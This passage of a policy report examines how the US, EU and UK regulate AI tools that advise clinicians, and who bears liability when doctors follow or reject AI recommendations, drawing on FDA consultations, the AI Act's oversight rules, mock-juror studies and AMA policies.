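
A small technical choice can also bring a checker under device regulation. ATARI, the prototype that judged left-right errors in radiology reports, was slightly more accurate when it could query the image as well as the text. But that version analyses a medical image, so it fails the first condition.

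The triage flag is clearly a device. Software that works from text can be one too, since the FDA regulates software that reads a radiologist's findings to decide whether a stroke patient should transfer to a larger hospital. A filter that searches patient messages for emergencies would therefore probably be a device. Device status is not evidence that patients benefit, since the review of 1,357 authorised devices linked only three to trials with patient-centred main outcomes.

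### The FDA's consultation on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which includes LLMs. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the discussion paper contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance. Because it covers devices, it does not change the four conditions for exempt software.

The FDA suggests testing such a device somewhat as medical schools test doctors, first on benchmarks and then with clinical confirmation that it performs as intended. Monitoring after launch would be stricter for riskier devices. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* reports that the clinical evidence could come from past patient information, running the device without affecting care, clinician review or a clinical study, depending on the risk. These options largely match the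 stages of testing described earlier, but the paper does not specify which risks would call for which stage.

The paper also addresses devices built on another company's model. The model's developer could file information about it with the FDA. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that this filing would not authorise any medical use, and that the device's maker would still have to show that the device is safe and effective. That requirement is sensible because a model's general test results cannot show how it behaves with one clinic's records and instructions.

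The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight. In June it had adopted policies under which AI should be "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker", according to *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*. That position is close to recommendation support. The association also wants common standards for showing the evidence behind a tool's advice, according to TechTarget.

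The FDA's consultation closed to comments on 19 October. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported on 3 November that patients, providers and companies had sent hundreds of comments and that the FDA still planned to develop a policy. The consultation had therefore produced no new rules by then.

### The European Union

EU law gives much less weight than US law to whether a clinician can check the output. In *Snitem and Philips France* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The naproxen warning, which US law probably exempts, would therefore be a device in the EU. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation generally puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, depending on how much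 harm a wrong decision could do. An independent body has to assess devices in these classes.

The AI Act builds on this classification by treating an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an independent assessment. Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions particularly for systems that give recommendations for human decisions. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

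Article 14 requires that somebody can override an output, but it does not require a person to approve each one, as the review step does. An order that goes to the pharmacy at five o'clock unless the doctor objects might comply, although the safeguards have to match the risk and an assessor could ask for more. The article also requires awareness of automation bias, which is a modest requirement. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating AI output, and those who received faulty advice still scored lower than those who did not.

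Manufacturers can combine the paperwork and assessment for the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. The Medical Device Regulation already applies, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, including emergency triage of patients, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of device law that would stop most of these duties from applying directly to medical devices.

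### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software with a medical purpose under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, while Northern Ireland follows EU device rules. Manufacturers can register devices in the lowest risk class without an independent assessment, and the older British rules put some software in that class that the EU's Rule 11 would place higher. NHS organisations in England must also follow a clinical safety standard when they introduce health software. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

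### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

In a negligence case in the United States or the United Kingdom, a patient must generally show that the clinician fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused the injury. A clinician cannot defend a wrong decision solely on the grounds that the AI recommended it, and is not automatically negligent for rejecting a recommendation that turns out to be correct.

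If the man with the painful knee were a heavy drinker and the paracetamol harmed his liver, a court would ask whether a competent doctor would have checked how much he drank before accepting the proposal. If the doctor instead dismissed the warning and naproxen damaged his kidneys, the patient's lawyer could show a jury the software's log, which would record that she had received the right advice with the kidney result beside it. A sound reason recorded at the time would help her, which is another argument for making reasons easy to record.

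Courts have given clinicians little guidance. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) examined US decisions about software in general, because so few concerned AI, and found 51 involving physical injury. There appears to be no leading judgment on whether a clinician was negligent for following or rejecting an LLM's advice.

Experiments with mock jurors provide some indirect evidence about liability. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked US adults to judge an invented lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In the version about bleeding in the brain, about 73% sided with the patient when an AI system had flagged the bleed, compared with about 56% when the radiologist had used no AI and 50% when the AI had also missed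 the bleed. Participants who were told how often the AI made mistakes were less inclined to blame the radiologist.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked mock jurors to judge a doctor who had chosen a drug dose with advice from an AI system, after which the patient came to harm. Jurors judged the doctor more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting its advice did not similarly improve their judgement of the doctor.

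Participants in both experiments read short descriptions, heard no expert witnesses, did not deliberate as a jury does, and knew that nobody would have to pay. Many real claims also settle before a jury hears them. The percentages are therefore poor predictions of verdicts, but the direction of the effect is plausible because a recorded warning makes an error look avoidable.

Doctors who expect to be blamed for overruling the AI have a reason to accept its outputs against their own judgement. In the earlier model of 1,000 reviewed cases, the reviewer left 35 errors when her mistakes were unrelated to the system's. If fear of a lawsuit led her to accept every output, all 50 of the system's errors would remain. In the version where every correct output she rejected led to an error, accepting everything would reduce the errors from 119 to 50. Legal pressure to agree with the system is therefore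 harmful only when the reviewer's own judgement would reduce errors, which is when review is worth having.

### What doctors' organisations want

The American Medical Association's 2026 physician survey found that 81% of physicians used AI in their work, most commonly to summarise research and write documentation. Respondents ranked clear liability rules highest among regulatory measures that would increase their trust in AI.

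On 9 November the American Medical Association adopted a policy to seek laws that protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. It also wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable when a defective product harms a patient. According to Vesti.ru, a Russian news site relaying an Axios report, the association also wants institutions that require staff to use the tools to be liable. These are proposals from a body that represents doctors, and they do not change the law.

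The proposal would reduce the pressure on doctors to accept bad advice, but it could also protect those who reject advice carelessly, which was the more common problem in the Kenyan trial. A narrower rule could protect only doctors who record a clinical reason for rejecting it.

It is also unclear how much the second part would help a doctor who follows wrong advice. Suppose a vendor discloses that 5% of its system's proposals are wrong, and one of those proposals harms a patient. A court might not call the product defective, because it performed as described. The doctor who accepted the proposal could then still be the easiest person to sue.

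### Who should carry the blame

Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), argues that people with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Mandatory review can put doctors in that position. The primary care doctor who skimmed 150 AI-drafted messages a day would send about five faulty ones a day in her own name, or some 1,100 over 220 working days. She did not choose the number of drafts, the time allowed or the model. Each error looks obvious when a lawyer presents it alone, even though a competent colleague would have missed many of them too.

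The argument for keeping a doctor responsible is that patients need a named person with the authority to reject the AI's recommendation. A doctor can be questioned about her reasons, can notice that a patient smells of alcohol, and owes the patient a professional duty that a software company does not. Without a responsible doctor, an injured patient might have to find a fault in a proprietary model that has changed since the visit. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* reports that a framework from the American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society keeps physicians ultimately responsible for decisions that reflect a patient's goals and preferences.

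The same article describes a *JAMA* viewpoint that rejects the premise of human review and predicts that AI alone is likely to do better than physicians, with or without AI, in the cognitive parts of medicine. Two of its authors, the founder of Khosla Ventures and the head of Curai Health, have a commercial interest in that future. Even if the prediction proved right, greater accuracy would not settle who compensates patients the system still harms.

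The reply makes a good case for having a named decision-maker, but a weaker one for making her bear all the liability. She could be liable for how she handled the cases she had a fair chance to check, the hospital for the workload, and the vendor for the product. This division fits the criteria in the American Medical Association's governance framework, which, as Kallur reports them, include control and the ability to prevent harm. A hospital that gives a doctor 36 seconds per message has more control over the errors she misses than she does.

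The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. A patient injured by a defective system can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and a court may presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive leaves the doctor's duty of care in place, so a patient could bring claims against both the doctor and the manufacturer.
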